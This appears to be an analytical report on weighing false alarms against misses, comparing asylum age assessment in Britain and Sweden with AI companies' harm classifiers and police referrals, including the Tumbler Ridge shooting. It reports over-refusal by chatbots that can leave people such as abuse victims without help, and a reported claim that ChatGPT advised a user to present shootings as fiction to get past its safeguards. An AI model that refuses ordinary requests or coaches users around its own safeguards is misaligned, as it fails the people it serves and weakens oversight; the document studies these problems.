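The journalist in the Oversight Board's case had to wait while threats against her stayed online. She got a review only because she knew people who worked at Meta. The first time they escalated her complaint, the company removed a post that insulted her, but it acted on the two bullseye pictures only after a second escalation. The board thought the delay had exposed her to "intolerable risk" and was also unfair to the account's owner, since earlier penalties might have given him a chance to change his behaviour.

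Delay also makes fewer inquiries worthwhile. If it raised the burden of an inquiry from 0.2 to 0.6, the council in the earlier calculation would want one only when the probability of adulthood was between 60% and 70%, even if inquiries were never wrong.

Supporters reply that a good temporary measure can prevent much of this harm. The Oversight Board criticised Meta for having no penalty for serious threats to safety between its ordinary strikes and a permanent ban. On Instagram, the usual penalty before a ban is losing the ability to broadcast live, which many users never do. Meta had imposed it on this account ten times without much effect. The board suggested making an account read-only for a set period, so that its owner can't post but doesn't lose everything. A company could do the same while a reviewer investigates, and easily reverse it if the suspicion proves wrong.

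Provisional treatment is much harder to get right in age assessment. Putting a possible 19-year-old in a children's home protects him if he is 17, but the other residents bear the risk until his age is settled. The precautions the EUAA recommends reduce that risk only if the home has enough staff to carry them out. And some decisions can't wait for an inquiry. If a user names a victim and says the attack is tonight, the company has to use the evidence it already has to decide whether to call the police.

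### Billions of messages

A chatbot company can't give every doubtful message anything like a Merton assessment. Suppose it receives a billion messages a day and flags 0.05% of them, the rate Anthropic reported for its new classifiers. Reviewing those 500,000 flags at five minutes each would take nearly 6,000 people working seven hours a day. The reviewers would also be reading many private conversations, most of them probably harmless, and many users would consider that a harm in itself.

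The company can save human review for actions that are hard to reverse and rely on an automated second check for refusals. If one flag in 1,000 leads to a proposed ban or police report, reviewers would get 500 cases a day, and a staff of about 70 could spend an hour on each.

Reviewing only appeals would need even fewer staff, but it would miss people who give up or don't know they can appeal. It would also do nothing about misses, since nobody appeals those. Supporters of this view don't want a score to decide anything alone, but even if the company reviews every flag, the score alone still decides the cases below the lower threshold.

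### When the inquiry ends in doubt

Two social workers may interview a young man, speak to his teacher, hear his answers to their concerns and still not know whether he is 17 or 19. English law then requires them to decide on the balance of probabilities and give him the benefit of any remaining doubt. Both rules come from the other views, because the fourth view has no rule for cases where there is nothing more to find out.

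Supporters can fairly answer that a good inquiry leaves fewer people in that position. If it settles 700 out of 1,000 doubtful age claims, officials don't have to guess about those. For the other 300, they still have to choose a ratio for weighing the two errors, a cap on the graver error or a threshold of 50%.

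## Which error does more harm, and who may decide

How much worse one error is than the other is partly a question of fact. A council that considers treating a child as an adult twice as bad as the reverse has a view about what happens to children in adult hotels and to children who share a home with an adult. In principle, someone could check that view, but the records in age assessment mostly concern one error, and those in AI mostly concern the other.

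### What the records hold on age

British officials have documented hundreds of cases in which they treated a child as an adult. Border officers judged 1,885 people to be adults in the second half of 2025, and EIN reports that fuller assessments had since found 326 of them to be children. The Helen Bamber Foundation collected figures for the whole of 2025 from 85 councils, which had finished assessing 1,454 young people referred from adult accommodation or detention and accepted 755 as children. The two counts probably overlap.

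Much less is recorded about the effects of these wrong decisions than about their number. GMIAU, an immigration law charity in Manchester, describes children in asylum hotels who felt deeply unsafe and isolated, some of whom had signed a form declaring themselves adults without understanding it. The chief inspector of borders also heard from young people whose mental health had suffered. This testimony is credible, but it comes only from people who reached a charity or an inspector, so we can't infer from it how many of the 755 were assaulted, exploited or ill.

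Even the number of adults wrongly treated as children is known only roughly. Councils found the person to be an adult in 28% of their assessments between July 2025 and March 2026, and some of those people will have spent weeks in children's placements first. The public evidence on whether any child came to harm as a result consists mainly of a few notorious crimes. In 2016 a resident of a Swedish home for unaccompanied minors killed Alexandra Mezher, who worked there. He had said he was 15, and the authorities later concluded that he was an adult. In 2022 a young Afghan murdered Thomas Roberts, aged 21, in Bournemouth. The murderer had gone into foster care and a secondary school after telling British officials he was 14, when he was about 18.

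These cases are terrible, but they are weak evidence about the danger people usually have in mind, because neither victim was a child who lived or studied with the killer. It is also unclear how much the mistake about age contributed to the deaths, since a real 15-year-old can kill someone too.

The records differ because a boy wrongly housed with adults has every reason to complain, while a 22-year-old wrongly housed with children has no reason to correct the mistake. Lawyers and charities count the cases they help with, and when a council accepts the boy's age, it creates a record of the mistake. If the 22-year-old bullies another resident, staff may log the incident without learning that his recorded age was wrong.

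So the number of known cases can't be used to work out how much worse a single error of one kind is than a single error of the other. The EU asylum agency's argument that a misplaced adult is easier to manage than a misplaced child is plausible, but it is not a measurement. Councils and the Home Office could come closer to measuring the difference by logging serious incidents in both kinds of housing that involve anyone whose recorded age turned out to be wrong, and comparing the rates with those for residents placed correctly.

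### What the records hold on AI

With AI, misses are better documented than false positives because a miss can end in a death and a lawsuit. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, notes that the US Congress held hearings after the parents of a 16-year-old blamed ChatGPT for his suicide. The families of the Tumbler Ridge victims have filed dozens of claims. These are still allegations, but the victims are named and there are chat logs.

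A refusal that hurts someone usually leaves no record of the harm. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to stop her husband tracking her phone, and it refuses because the question resembles a request for help with hacking. She closes the window. She may find the answer elsewhere, or her husband may track her down. Developers' over-refusal rates don't show how often either happens, because the tests mostly use prompts written by researchers, not questions from real people whose lives could be followed afterward. The same is true of questions about overdoses, abuse and self-harm. There is therefore very little evidence either way on whether refusals do serious harm.

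OpenAI has told the public almost nothing about its referrals to the police, although wrongful ones should be easier to document because an arrest creates a file. According to Rijo, the company claimed that the referrals were disrupting violent plots and linked to two news stories in support. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about the Brazilian farmer who spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. After his release, he had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his eight-year-old son. The rest of the quarter's 200 or more referrals remain unexplained. Users who lose their accounts are a little more visible, as the complaints about Meta's bans showed, but mostly when they have a large following or a journalist's attention.

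### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, in northern British Columbia. She had described scenarios involving gun violence. Van Dort, a law student, writes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that about a dozen employees looked at the posts. The company's rule was to report only "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Employees discussed calling the police, but the company decided that nothing in the account amounted to "credible and imminent planning", and it banned her without telling anyone.

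British Columbia gives a different account of that discussion, alleging that the review team recommended a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested this allegation. If it is true, the reviewers may have thought the case met the threshold, and the failure lay with whoever could overrule them.

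After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for spotting banned users missed. The company discovered the account only after her name became public. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school and killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself.

Two weeks later, O'Leary told the Canadian government that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time for the company to identify a risk of imminent violence, and mental health experts help with difficult cases. The company would have referred the June account under these criteria. In her letter, she dated the work with experts to "several months ago", so at least some of it seems to have begun before the attack. Diab reports in *Should AI Companies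 Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that in March the company agreed to review past cases again under the new rules. Any company that lowers a threshold should review its past cases immediately, because those that fell just short of the old threshold are the most likely to meet the new one.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current procedure. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation in context and considers the user's behaviour over time. A small share of cases goes on to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and the company notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible" risk. The wording of the standard has hardly changed since 2025, but the threshold is lower in practice because the company now needs less evidence to consider the standard met.

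Outsiders can't tell how much lower the threshold is. OpenAI reported over 200 referrals for July to September 2026 but gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so we don't know how much the number rose. It also did not say how many referrals led to charges. The company has promised a safety report in early 2027, though Rijo points out that it has not committed to publishing error rates or referrals by country. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes intermediate steps that the company announced at the same time. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation with someone who seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening.

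The legal dispute is about whether OpenAI owed the victims anything. In September the company asked the California court to send the cases to British Columbia, whose courts and jurors it called "best suited" to assess them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that on 7 December the company argued that it had no duty to warn. A psychotherapist may have to act when a patient threatens an identifiable person, but OpenAI denies that it is in that position. It also said that ChatGPT had refused over 1,800 of her prompts and had advised her more than 500 times to get professional help.

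Those figures can support either side, since they suggest both that the chatbot's trained refusals often worked and that the company's systems had a very large number of warning signs to add up. According to OpenAI, she wrote after a run of cautious answers that she would switch to another AI model, and her use then fell by more than 90%. If so, the refusals may have prevented less harm than their number suggests, since she could ask elsewhere.

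Outsiders have not been able to judge what the reviewers saw in June 2025, because OpenAI fought to keep the logs sealed. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a judge rejected most of that request on 3 December and allowed only narrow redactions. It also describes reporting by the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to get round its safeguards by presenting shootings as fictional. If the logs confirm this, part of the failure was a miss by the chatbot itself that no change to the threshold for alerting police would have fixed.

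### What a call would have achieved

British Columbia argues that one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack. But Diab notes that the police already knew her well. Officers had gone to the house several times over her mental health, and she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. The police had also seized guns from the household, and the lawful owner then petitioned to get them back. A report from OpenAI might have added little to what the police knew, or it might have been the one piece of evidence that connected her illness and the guns to a plan.

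The case for referring such accounts therefore depends on how many would lead to an attack and how often a police visit would prevent one. The table applies the expected-cost formula to invented values. It shows how many times worse an attack would have to be than a mistaken visit before the company should report every account like this one.

| Accounts that would lead to an attack | If a visit stops half of attacks | If a visit stops one in ten |
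|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 200 | About 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 2,000 | About 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 20,000 | About 100,000 |

Many people would say that eight deaths are more than 2,000 times as bad as an awkward conversation on a doorstep, and on that view OpenAI should report even when an attack is very unlikely. The claim that they are 100,000 times as bad as 54 days in a cell is much harder to defend. Nobody outside the company knows which row is realistic, and the company may not know either.

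After an attack, people tend to feel that they do know. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 by giving people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who were told the outcome rated it as more likely, on the facts given, than those who weren't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found a related effect in 1988. People thought worse of a surgeon's decision to operate if the patient died, although the surgeon had known the same things beforehand in both cases.

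Hindsight also distorts how people judge the harm each error does. After a miss, people can learn the victims' names and meet their families, but they know those whom a lower threshold would have exposed to the police only as a statistic. The distortion can also run the other way. A referral that prevents a killing can look exactly like a false alarm, because nobody has died and the man in custody says he did nothing.

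Geist proposes judging OpenAI on its process and whether the company followed it. In an interview for BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he said the process sounded "quite reasonable". This approach guards against hindsight in a single case, but it doesn't address whether the company's threshold was right. A better test is to give people a sample of flagged accounts from the same month, including this one, without telling them the outcomes, and ask which they would refer.

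### The case against a lower threshold

The privacy argument would be strong even if every report to the police were well meant. Chatbots receive an enormous amount of violent language from people who are writing crime novels, playing games or complaining about their families. Diab argues that companies are badly placed to find the few who mean it. Assessing threats is difficult even for clinicians who can look at someone's psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons, and OpenAI has only fragments of text.

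He also expects a legal duty to report to make companies too cautious. If a company risks a penalty for each threat it fails to report but none for a mistaken report, it will send the police anything ambiguous. The police would then have to collect the missing context for every case. Mike Zajko, a sociologist quoted by BetaKit, adds that the police lack the expertise to evaluate much of this material, including messages from people with mental health problems.

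A police visit can itself do harm. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, OpenAI defended its high threshold partly by arguing that "over-enforcement" could hurt young people, for example if officers turned up unannounced. Van Dort, who favours a duty to report, accepts that the arrival of police can frighten someone and escalate a situation that was not dangerous.

The threshold can also affect people who are never reported, by changing what they say. Someone frightened by his own violent thoughts might tell a chatbot about them and accept its advice to see a doctor. If he believes the chatbot could call the police, he may tell nobody. A lower threshold could therefore cause some of the violence it was meant to stop. Diab predicts this effect but doesn't measure it, and measuring it would be hard because it consists of conversations that don't happen.

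Geist objects more broadly that chatbots are only one of the services that carry people's private writing. Few people would want Google to read their emails and report suspicious ones, and he sees no real difference between that and doing the same with chats. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article in The Epoch Times, makes the related point that if companies volunteer private chats, the police may get material they would otherwise need a judge's permission to see.

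OpenAI already scans conversations and has people read some of them. Where a company does this, the objection to surveillance applies more to the scanning than to the threshold for referring a conversation to the police. But a referral intrudes further and has far worse consequences, and a legal duty could also push companies that scan very little into scanning everything.

Supporters of a duty point out that the law already requires some private firms to report suspicions. In the US, online companies must report child abuse material when they find it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026, several hundred times its rate of referrals for violence. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because an abuse image is usually itself evidence of a crime, while a paragraph about a shooting is at most evidence that someone may commit one later.

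Van Dort suggests a compromise in which companies report to a tipline and experts decide what the police should see. That could reduce mistaken visits, and it would take the decision away from a company worried about lawsuits. Diab replies that the experts would have only the same fragments as the company. As with any second review, they would help only if they could find out something new, such as whether the person has a gun. That would require access to police or medical records, which would create another privacy problem.

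### Why the expert cannot stay neutral

The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that a doctor or an engineer can't avoid value judgements by sticking to the evidence. He reasoned that evidence never makes a scientific claim completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We demand much more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Accepting and rejecting claims is part of a scientist's job, so making value judgements is too.

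Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept anything; they can report a probability and let whoever uses it weigh the consequences. On this view, the age assessor reports only that the person is 77% likely to be an adult, and the classifier's developer supplies only a calibrated score. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who states that the probability is 77% has to accept that claim, and so must again decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

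That answer is a little too quick, because a scientist can also hold the 77% tentatively, and the value judgement matters less the further back we push it. Heather Douglas made the argument more practical in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by pointing to choices that scientists make long before the conclusion. Her main example was research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver on different occasions and disagreed about how many showed tumours. The final probability therefore depends on how they classify the borderline slides. Calling them cancerous makes the chemical look more dangerous and may lead to unnecessary regulation, while calling them healthy risks leaving people exposed.

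The same thing happens in age assessment when a reader has to decide whether a collarbone is at stage 3b or 3c, and in AI when a company pays people to label messages as harmful or harmless. If the instructions tell labelers to mark doubtful messages as harmful, the classifier learns to give such messages higher scores. This shifts the balance between false alarms and misses before anyone has chosen a threshold.

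In her later book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argued that values may help scientists decide how much evidence is enough but may not take the place of evidence. An assessor who thinks it dreadful to detain a child can demand more proof of adulthood, but can't count that feeling as evidence that this person is 17.

Jeffrey's advice is still worth following, because a doctor who reports a likelihood ratio leaves far more of the decision to others than one who writes "adult". But someone should also tell the doctor, and the people who label messages, how to treat borderline cases. Otherwise each of them will apply their own cost ratio, and nobody will know what it was.

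### Who should set the ratio

The company has the best information and can act within minutes, but its own losses aren't proportional to the harm its errors do to others. The families of eight victims will sue, while a user who gets a wrongful police visit rarely will, and may not know where the tip came from. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI has a strong commercial reason to report too much, just as a company worried about its reputation for privacy might report too little. O'Leary's letter shows how the ratio is currently set, with a company promising changes after ministers have told it what they expect.

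Courts can protect people who have no influence over a company or a government. But a court usually sees one case at a time, after serious harm has happened, when hindsight is strongest. A jury that hears from the Tumbler Ridge families will not hear from the thousands of users whom a lower threshold would affect. The UK Supreme Court was arguably wise in *BF (Eritrea)* to rule on whether the Home Office's guidance was lawful and leave the policy choice to the government.

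A legislature can decide publicly and in advance for everyone, and voters can punish it for a bad choice. Canada has begun to do this with Bill C-34, though the bill stops well short of setting a threshold. It would create a Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. Chatbot companies would have to disclose any criteria they use for notifying the RCMP. British Columbia's premier had called for a consistent national threshold, CKOM reports. The province's attorney general complained that the bill contains no duty to report, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

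Geist also puts disclosure first, which makes sense because nobody can argue about a threshold they haven't seen. The bill's rules for social media go further and require companies to state how often they notified the police. But the text from the Parliament of Canada also forbids a social media company from mentioning a report to the police when it tells a user what it did about flagged content. This protects investigations, but it may also keep the people best able to identify a false alarm from learning that there was one.

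The boy on the English coast can't vote, and neither can the children in the home where he might live, so a legislature that answers only to voters may undervalue both errors in age assessment, or count only the one that newspapers report. The legislature should still set the ratio, or a range for it, because no other body can do so openly and for everyone. But it should first hear from care leavers, foster carers, former claimants and people the police have wrongly visited, and courts should be able to strike down a choice that ignores somebody's basic rights.

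Researchers have occasionally asked the public directly how much worse one error is than the other. For *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results* (2000), Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and colleagues surveyed American women about breast screening. Of those who answered, 63% thought that 500 or more false alarms for each life saved was reasonable, and 37% would have accepted 10,000 or more. Both errors could happen to these women, so their answers are unusually good evidence of how much harm each error does.

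*Error Aversions and Due Process* (Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell, 2023) surveyed more than 12,000 Americans about criminal trials, where most people expect others to bear the errors. A majority rated convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one as equally bad, whereas Blackstone thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. A legislature that adopted the majority's ratio would have to weaken defendants' current protections, so such a survey can inform the choice of ratio but shouldn't determine it.

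Nobody seems to have run a comparable survey on age assessment or on AI companies' reports to the police. The answers would probably depend on how the question describes the people. Respondents who read about a frightened 16-year-old in an adult hotel may give a very different ratio from those who read about a 22-year-old man in a class of teenagers. A fair survey would have to describe both to everyone.

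## Whether error rates near the threshold can be known

A legislature that caps the share of children treated as adults at 1% can check whether officials keep to the cap only if someone knows the true ages in enough cases to count the mistakes. In age assessment, true ages are rarely known, because officials order tests when nobody can prove how old the person is.

Researchers estimate a method's error rates by trying it on people whose birth dates they know, but they often learn little about cases near the threshold. A method can look accurate if most of the sample is 15 or 23, while officials mainly send people for testing when they can't tell whether the person is under 18. One Swedish government study of knee scans covered 119 males aged 14 to 21 but left out everyone within six months of his next birthday, as Mostad and Tamsen pointed out in *Error rates for unvalidated medical age assessment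 procedures* (2018). It therefore included no boys between 17 and a half and 18, the children a knee scan is most likely to misclassify.

### Sweden's knees and wisdom teeth

About 35,000 unaccompanied children applied for asylum in Sweden in the autumn of 2015, many without reliable papers. The government told its forensic medicine agency to start assessing ages quickly, and the agency began in March 2017. *Granskning av Rättsmedicinalverkets metod för medicinsk åldersbedömning i asylprocessen* (Utredningen om medicinsk åldersbedömning, 2021), the report of an official inquiry, later examined the method.

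Two radiologists looked at an MRI scan of each person's knee, and two dentists looked at an X-ray of the lower wisdom teeth. A knee or tooth counted as mature only if both readers judged it mature. If the knee or a tooth counted as mature, the agency reported that a male was probably 18 or over. The Swedish Migration Agency made the final decision, but Mostad and Tamsen write that the procedure worked in practice as a rule for sorting people into children and adults.

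Children face a higher risk of error when either of two tests can classify them as adults. Fredrik Tamsen, a forensic doctor, made this point in a Swedish medical journal in September 2017, according to *Sammanställning av kritiken mot medicinska åldersbedömningar år 2017 och framåt* (2019), a timeline by Barnens Asylrättscentrum, a legal advice centre for asylum seekers. If each test is wrong about 10% of children and the errors are independent, the combined risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. The agency had put it at 10%.

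Tamsen and the statistician Petter Mostad then tried to estimate the error rates from the agency's results for the 9,280 males it tested in 2017, without knowing anyone's age. (Their abstract gives 9,617 males, but that appears to include 337 females.) They worked in three steps.

1. They took rough maturity curves from published studies. Half of males have a mature knee by about 18.5 and a mature wisdom tooth by about 19.5, and both ages could be wrong by a year or more.
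2. They made a rough guess at the ages of the people tested, with about 35% under 18, and allowed a wide margin around that too.
3. They simulated many combinations of curves and ages, and gave more weight to those that would produce results like the agency's.

Having two tests helped a great deal. The agency found 1,735 males with a mature knee and immature teeth, but only 348 with mature teeth and an immature knee. Knees must therefore mature earlier than teeth on average, by 1 to 1.5 years in the simulations. The agency had said that knees generally matured later. The final estimate was that only about 15% of the males were children.

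| | Classified as adults | Classified as children |
|---|---|---|
| Adults (about 7,900) | 7,260 | 581 |
| Children (about 1,380) | 550 | 826 |

(The rest had no usable result from either test.)

Mostad and Tamsen put the risk that the programme classified a child as an adult at 33%, a figure its critics can cite. Its defenders can cite another figure from the same model, that 93% of the people classified as adults really were adults. The first figure is a share of about 1,380 children. The second is a share of 7,810 adult results, most of which were correct because most of the people tested were adults. The procedure misclassified only 7% of adults, but they made up 41% of the child results.

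(The 550 children in the table are 40% of 1,380, not 33%. Mostad and Tamsen averaged each figure separately over their simulations, and those with more children also tended to have higher error rates.)

All of these estimates are very uncertain. The model's 95% range for the number of children classified as adults runs from 16 to 1,902.

### The agency's reply

In October 2018 Rättsmedicinalverket said it didn't matter if knees matured earlier than people had thought, because it had always assessed maturity in relation to age 18, and a closed growth zone in the knee was still unusual below that age. On its web page *Medical age assessment*, the agency estimates that about 9% of boys aged 15 to 17 have either a mature knee or a mature wisdom tooth, and that only 0.4% have both.

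The two sides agree about the clearest cases. In 2017, 4,176 males had both a mature knee and mature teeth, more than half of all adult results. The agency later estimated that 1.5% of such people are under 18, and Mostad and Tamsen estimated 1%. For people with a mature knee but immature teeth, the agency estimated 12% and Mostad and Tamsen estimated 19%, with a range from 1% to 64%.

The agency's reply also depends on how old the children were. By the agency's own estimates, given in the inquiry, the method classifies about 2% of 15-year-old boys as adults, 6% of 16-year-olds and 20% of 17-year-olds. With equal numbers of boys at each age, the average error rate is roughly 10%. If 70% are 17, 20% are 16 and 10% are 15, it is about 15%. Two statisticians, Johan Bring and Lars Rönnegård, argued that a single error rate for "children" is meaningless for this reason, and that a method has to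 be safe for 17-year-olds. They had already found mistakes in the statistics behind the official report that recommended knee scans, as they explain in Folkvett's *Åldersbestämningar en statistisk utmaning* (2018).

Rättsmedicinalverket's model statement for males, *Exempel på rättsmedicinskt utlåtande om ålder*, puts the risk of wrongly classifying a child as an adult at about 10% for children "close to 18". The agency later estimated that 10% is the average risk for boys aged 15 to 17, and that the risk at 17 is twice as high. Officials who relied on the statement's wording could easily have underestimated the risk for 17-year-olds.

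### Why the results can't settle the dispute

The agency assumes that the people tested are spread evenly between the ages of 15 and 21, so half of them are children. On that assumption, it estimates that the method classifies 10% of boys as adults and 22% of men as children. About 56% of the males tested should then have received a child result, but only 15% did in 2017.

One explanation is that the males tested were much older than the agency assumes. Another is that knees and teeth mature earlier than it assumes, so more children received adult results. The 2017 results alone can't show which is right. If everyone had been a year younger, and every knee and tooth had matured a year earlier, the agency would have recorded the same results, but more of the people tested would have been children.

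The error rates near the threshold can be known only from outside evidence about when knees and teeth mature, and the published studies disagree. In one dataset, 9.4% of 25-year-olds had an immature wisdom tooth, while in another study all 1,200 people between 20 and 25 had mature ones. When Mostad and Tamsen tried earlier and later maturity curves in their supplementary calculations, a child's estimated risk of being misclassified as an adult ranged from 20% to 48%.

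The uncertainty is also large for individual ages. A boy on his 17th birthday has an estimated 28% chance of an adult result, rising to 52% by age 17.9. For 17-year-olds as a group, the estimate is 41%, with a range from 12% to 70%. The comparison between the two errors is more certain, with an estimated 94% probability that children faced a higher risk of being misclassified than adults did.

The inquiry found that nobody had done an empirical study of the method as a whole. It concluded that the agency should have tried the method on people of known age before introducing it, though it accepted that the government had asked for speed. In 2017 the agency treated a mature knee as a sign of adulthood in both sexes, and 119 of the 337 females it tested had a mature knee but no tooth result pointing to adulthood. That year a study of people with known ages showed that most girls of 16 and 17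 already have mature knees. The agency changed its rule for females in March 2018. It could not have discovered the problem from its own test results, because they didn't include anyone's true age.

The inquiry was also supposed to commission research on knees and teeth in combination, but the government closed it early. The justice minister, Strömmer (2023), explained that politicians should not direct how agencies do research and develop their methods, and said the government trusted the agency's work.

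### Who gets a second look

Rättsmedicinalverket checked how often its two radiologists agreed, although two readers who agree can both be wrong. Its *Samstämmighet mellan läkare i medicinska åldersbedömningar* (2019) reports that they agreed on 95% of knees when the person had mature wisdom teeth, but only 86% when the person did not. The agency's explanation is that the second group is probably younger, so more of its knees are on the verge of maturity. A disagreement counted as "immature", so some doubtful cases were decided in the young person's favour.

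Outside experts disagreed with them much more often. German researchers who had helped develop this kind of knee scan gave second opinions on 137 knees that the agency had called mature, and thought that 75 (55%) were not. That rate can't be applied to all the knees the agency called mature, because the second opinions were sought privately, and people are more likely to seek one when they have reason to think the first was wrong.

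The same problem affects British statistics on the initial age decision. The chief inspector of borders looked at 100 decisions from 2023–24. Jha reports that councils later decided the ages of 29 people in the sample whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found 22 of them (76%) to be children. The Home Office's figure for the second half of 2025 is 17%.

| People officials had treated as adults | Found to be children | Share |
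|---|---|---|
| Inspector's sample, cases that councils later decided | 22 of 29 | 76% |
| July to December 2025, fuller assessments completed | 326 of 572 | 57% |
| Helen Bamber Foundation's figures from councils, 2025 | 755 of 1,454 | 52% |
| July to December 2025, everyone judged to be an adult | 326 of 1,885 | 17% |

The second and last rows describe the same 326 children. EIN reports that 949 of the 1,885 people went on to a fuller assessment. If the 377 pending cases are among them, assessors had completed 572 of these assessments. The 17% is calculated as if everyone else were an adult, including the 377 who were waiting and the 936 whom nobody reassessed.

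The error rate of the initial decision probably lies between 17% and 57%. The 57% figure is probably too high, because people who really are children have more reason to ask for another assessment, and a charity or council is more likely to take up the case of someone who looks young. Medical statisticians call this *verification bias*. The 17% figure is probably too low, because some of the people who were waiting or never reassessed will also be children.

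The estimated share of children depends heavily on the missing cases. If the 377 pending cases turn out like the completed ones, the share rises from 17% to 29%. If a tenth of the 936 people whom nobody reassessed are also children, it rises to 34%. At the extreme, if all of the missing people are children, it rises to 87%. The inspector's 29 cases don't narrow this range much. Even if they were a random sample of reassessed cases, the true share among reassessed cases could be anywhere from about 58% to 88%, and that range would not cover people who were never reassessed.

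The reassessments can be wrong too. Social workers should give a young person the benefit of any remaining doubt, so they may accept some adults as children. If they accepted 30% of the adults they assessed as children, and mistook only 5% of the children for adults, they would find 57% of people to be children when only about 42% were. The true figure could therefore be below even 17%, although most of the 326 would still be children on these assumptions.

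The Home Office warns against comparing officers' results with those of councils because officers decide quickly on appearance and demeanour alone, while council social workers have more time and information. The two groups also see different people. Councils assess many claimants whom officers have already accepted as possible children, so we would expect them to find fewer adults even if both groups used the same method.

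### When the right answer is a matter of opinion

AI companies have no equivalent of a birth record to check whether a message is harmful. To measure a classifier's errors, they usually pay people to label messages as harmful or harmless and treat those labels as the truth. This works well when nearly everyone agrees, but such agreement is less common near the threshold.

Suppose 60% of trained labellers would call the message about a former employer harmful. If the company asks three of them and takes the majority view, it will label the message harmful about 65% of the time and harmless about 35%. A classifier that always gave the answer most labellers favour would therefore appear to be wrong on roughly a third of messages like this one. If 95% of labellers would call a message harmful, the majority of three would do so more than 99% of the time.

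Asking more people reduces the role of chance but doesn't remove the disagreement. With 101 labellers, the majority would call the message harmful about 98% of the time, and about 40 people would still think it harmless. Some of them may have missed a detail, and others may interpret the company's policy differently. The company has to decide whose interpretation counts before it can measure the classifier's error rate.

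It could also leave disputed messages out of the test set, which would make the classifier look better without changing it. It would be more informative to publish error rates with and without the disputed messages, along with the share of messages that labellers disagreed about.

Misses are harder to count than false alarms. Reviewers usually see only the messages a classifier has flagged, so they can work out how many flags are wrong. But a missed message stays unread until something exposes it, as the attack in Tumbler Ridge did.

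OpenAI's figure of more than 200 police referrals in three months is even less informative than the British statistics. Rijo notes that the company didn't say how many users or conversations the referrals came from, or how many involved a threat to a specific person. If the next figure is 400, outsiders won't be able to tell whether OpenAI has more users, found more threats or lowered its threshold. Knowing the outcomes of the referrals would help, but they would need careful interpretation, since police can arrest a harmless person or fail to find evidence against a dangerous one. OpenAI's promised safety report may not include outcomes, since the company will decide which findings are "meaningful" enough to share.

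### Random audits and planted tests

A company can look for misses by having people read a random sample of unflagged messages. The sample has to be random, because reading only the messages that users complain about would repeat the problem with the British reassessments. In principle, a random audit can find kinds of harm that nobody thought to test for.

When harm is rare, the audit has to be enormous. The invented classifier from the start of this report caught 95 of 100 harmful messages in a million, leaving 5 among about 999,000 unflagged ones, or 1 in 200,000. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, a company would have to read n messages, where

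1 − (1 − 1/200,000)ⁿ = 0.95, which gives n ≈ 600,000.

Reviewing that many at five minutes each would keep about 30 people busy for a year. A smaller audit can be falsely reassuring. Reviewers who read 10,000 unflagged messages would find nothing harmful 37% of the time even if the classifier were switched off.

Reviewers' mistakes also matter more here. If they wrongly mark 0.1% of harmless messages as harmful, an audit of 600,000 messages would find about three real misses and wrongly count about 600 harmless messages as misses. Someone would have to reread all the messages marked harmful.

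The company can reduce the work by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. Suppose four of the five misses are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged messages. Auditing about 5,300 of those would give a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. To estimate the overall number of misses, the company would have to weight each audited message to account for its chance of being sampled. It would also have to check some low-scoring messages, because a classifier can be confidently wrong, as Chegini and colleagues found with reasoning.

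Planted tests work even when harmful messages are rare. The company sends messages it already knows to be harmful through the live system and counts how many the classifier catches. If the classifier catches 285 of 300, the catch rate for messages of that kind is probably between 92% and 97%. The company can also plant harmless messages that look suspicious, to measure false alarms near the threshold.

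But a catch rate measured with planted messages applies only to the kinds of message that the testers wrote. People who want to get past a classifier will try things that the testers didn't think of. Planted tests also can't be used to work out how many harmful messages there are in real traffic. If reviewers confirm 95 harmful messages among those the classifier flagged, the total could be about 100, if it catches 95% of real harmful messages, or about 190, if it catches only half.

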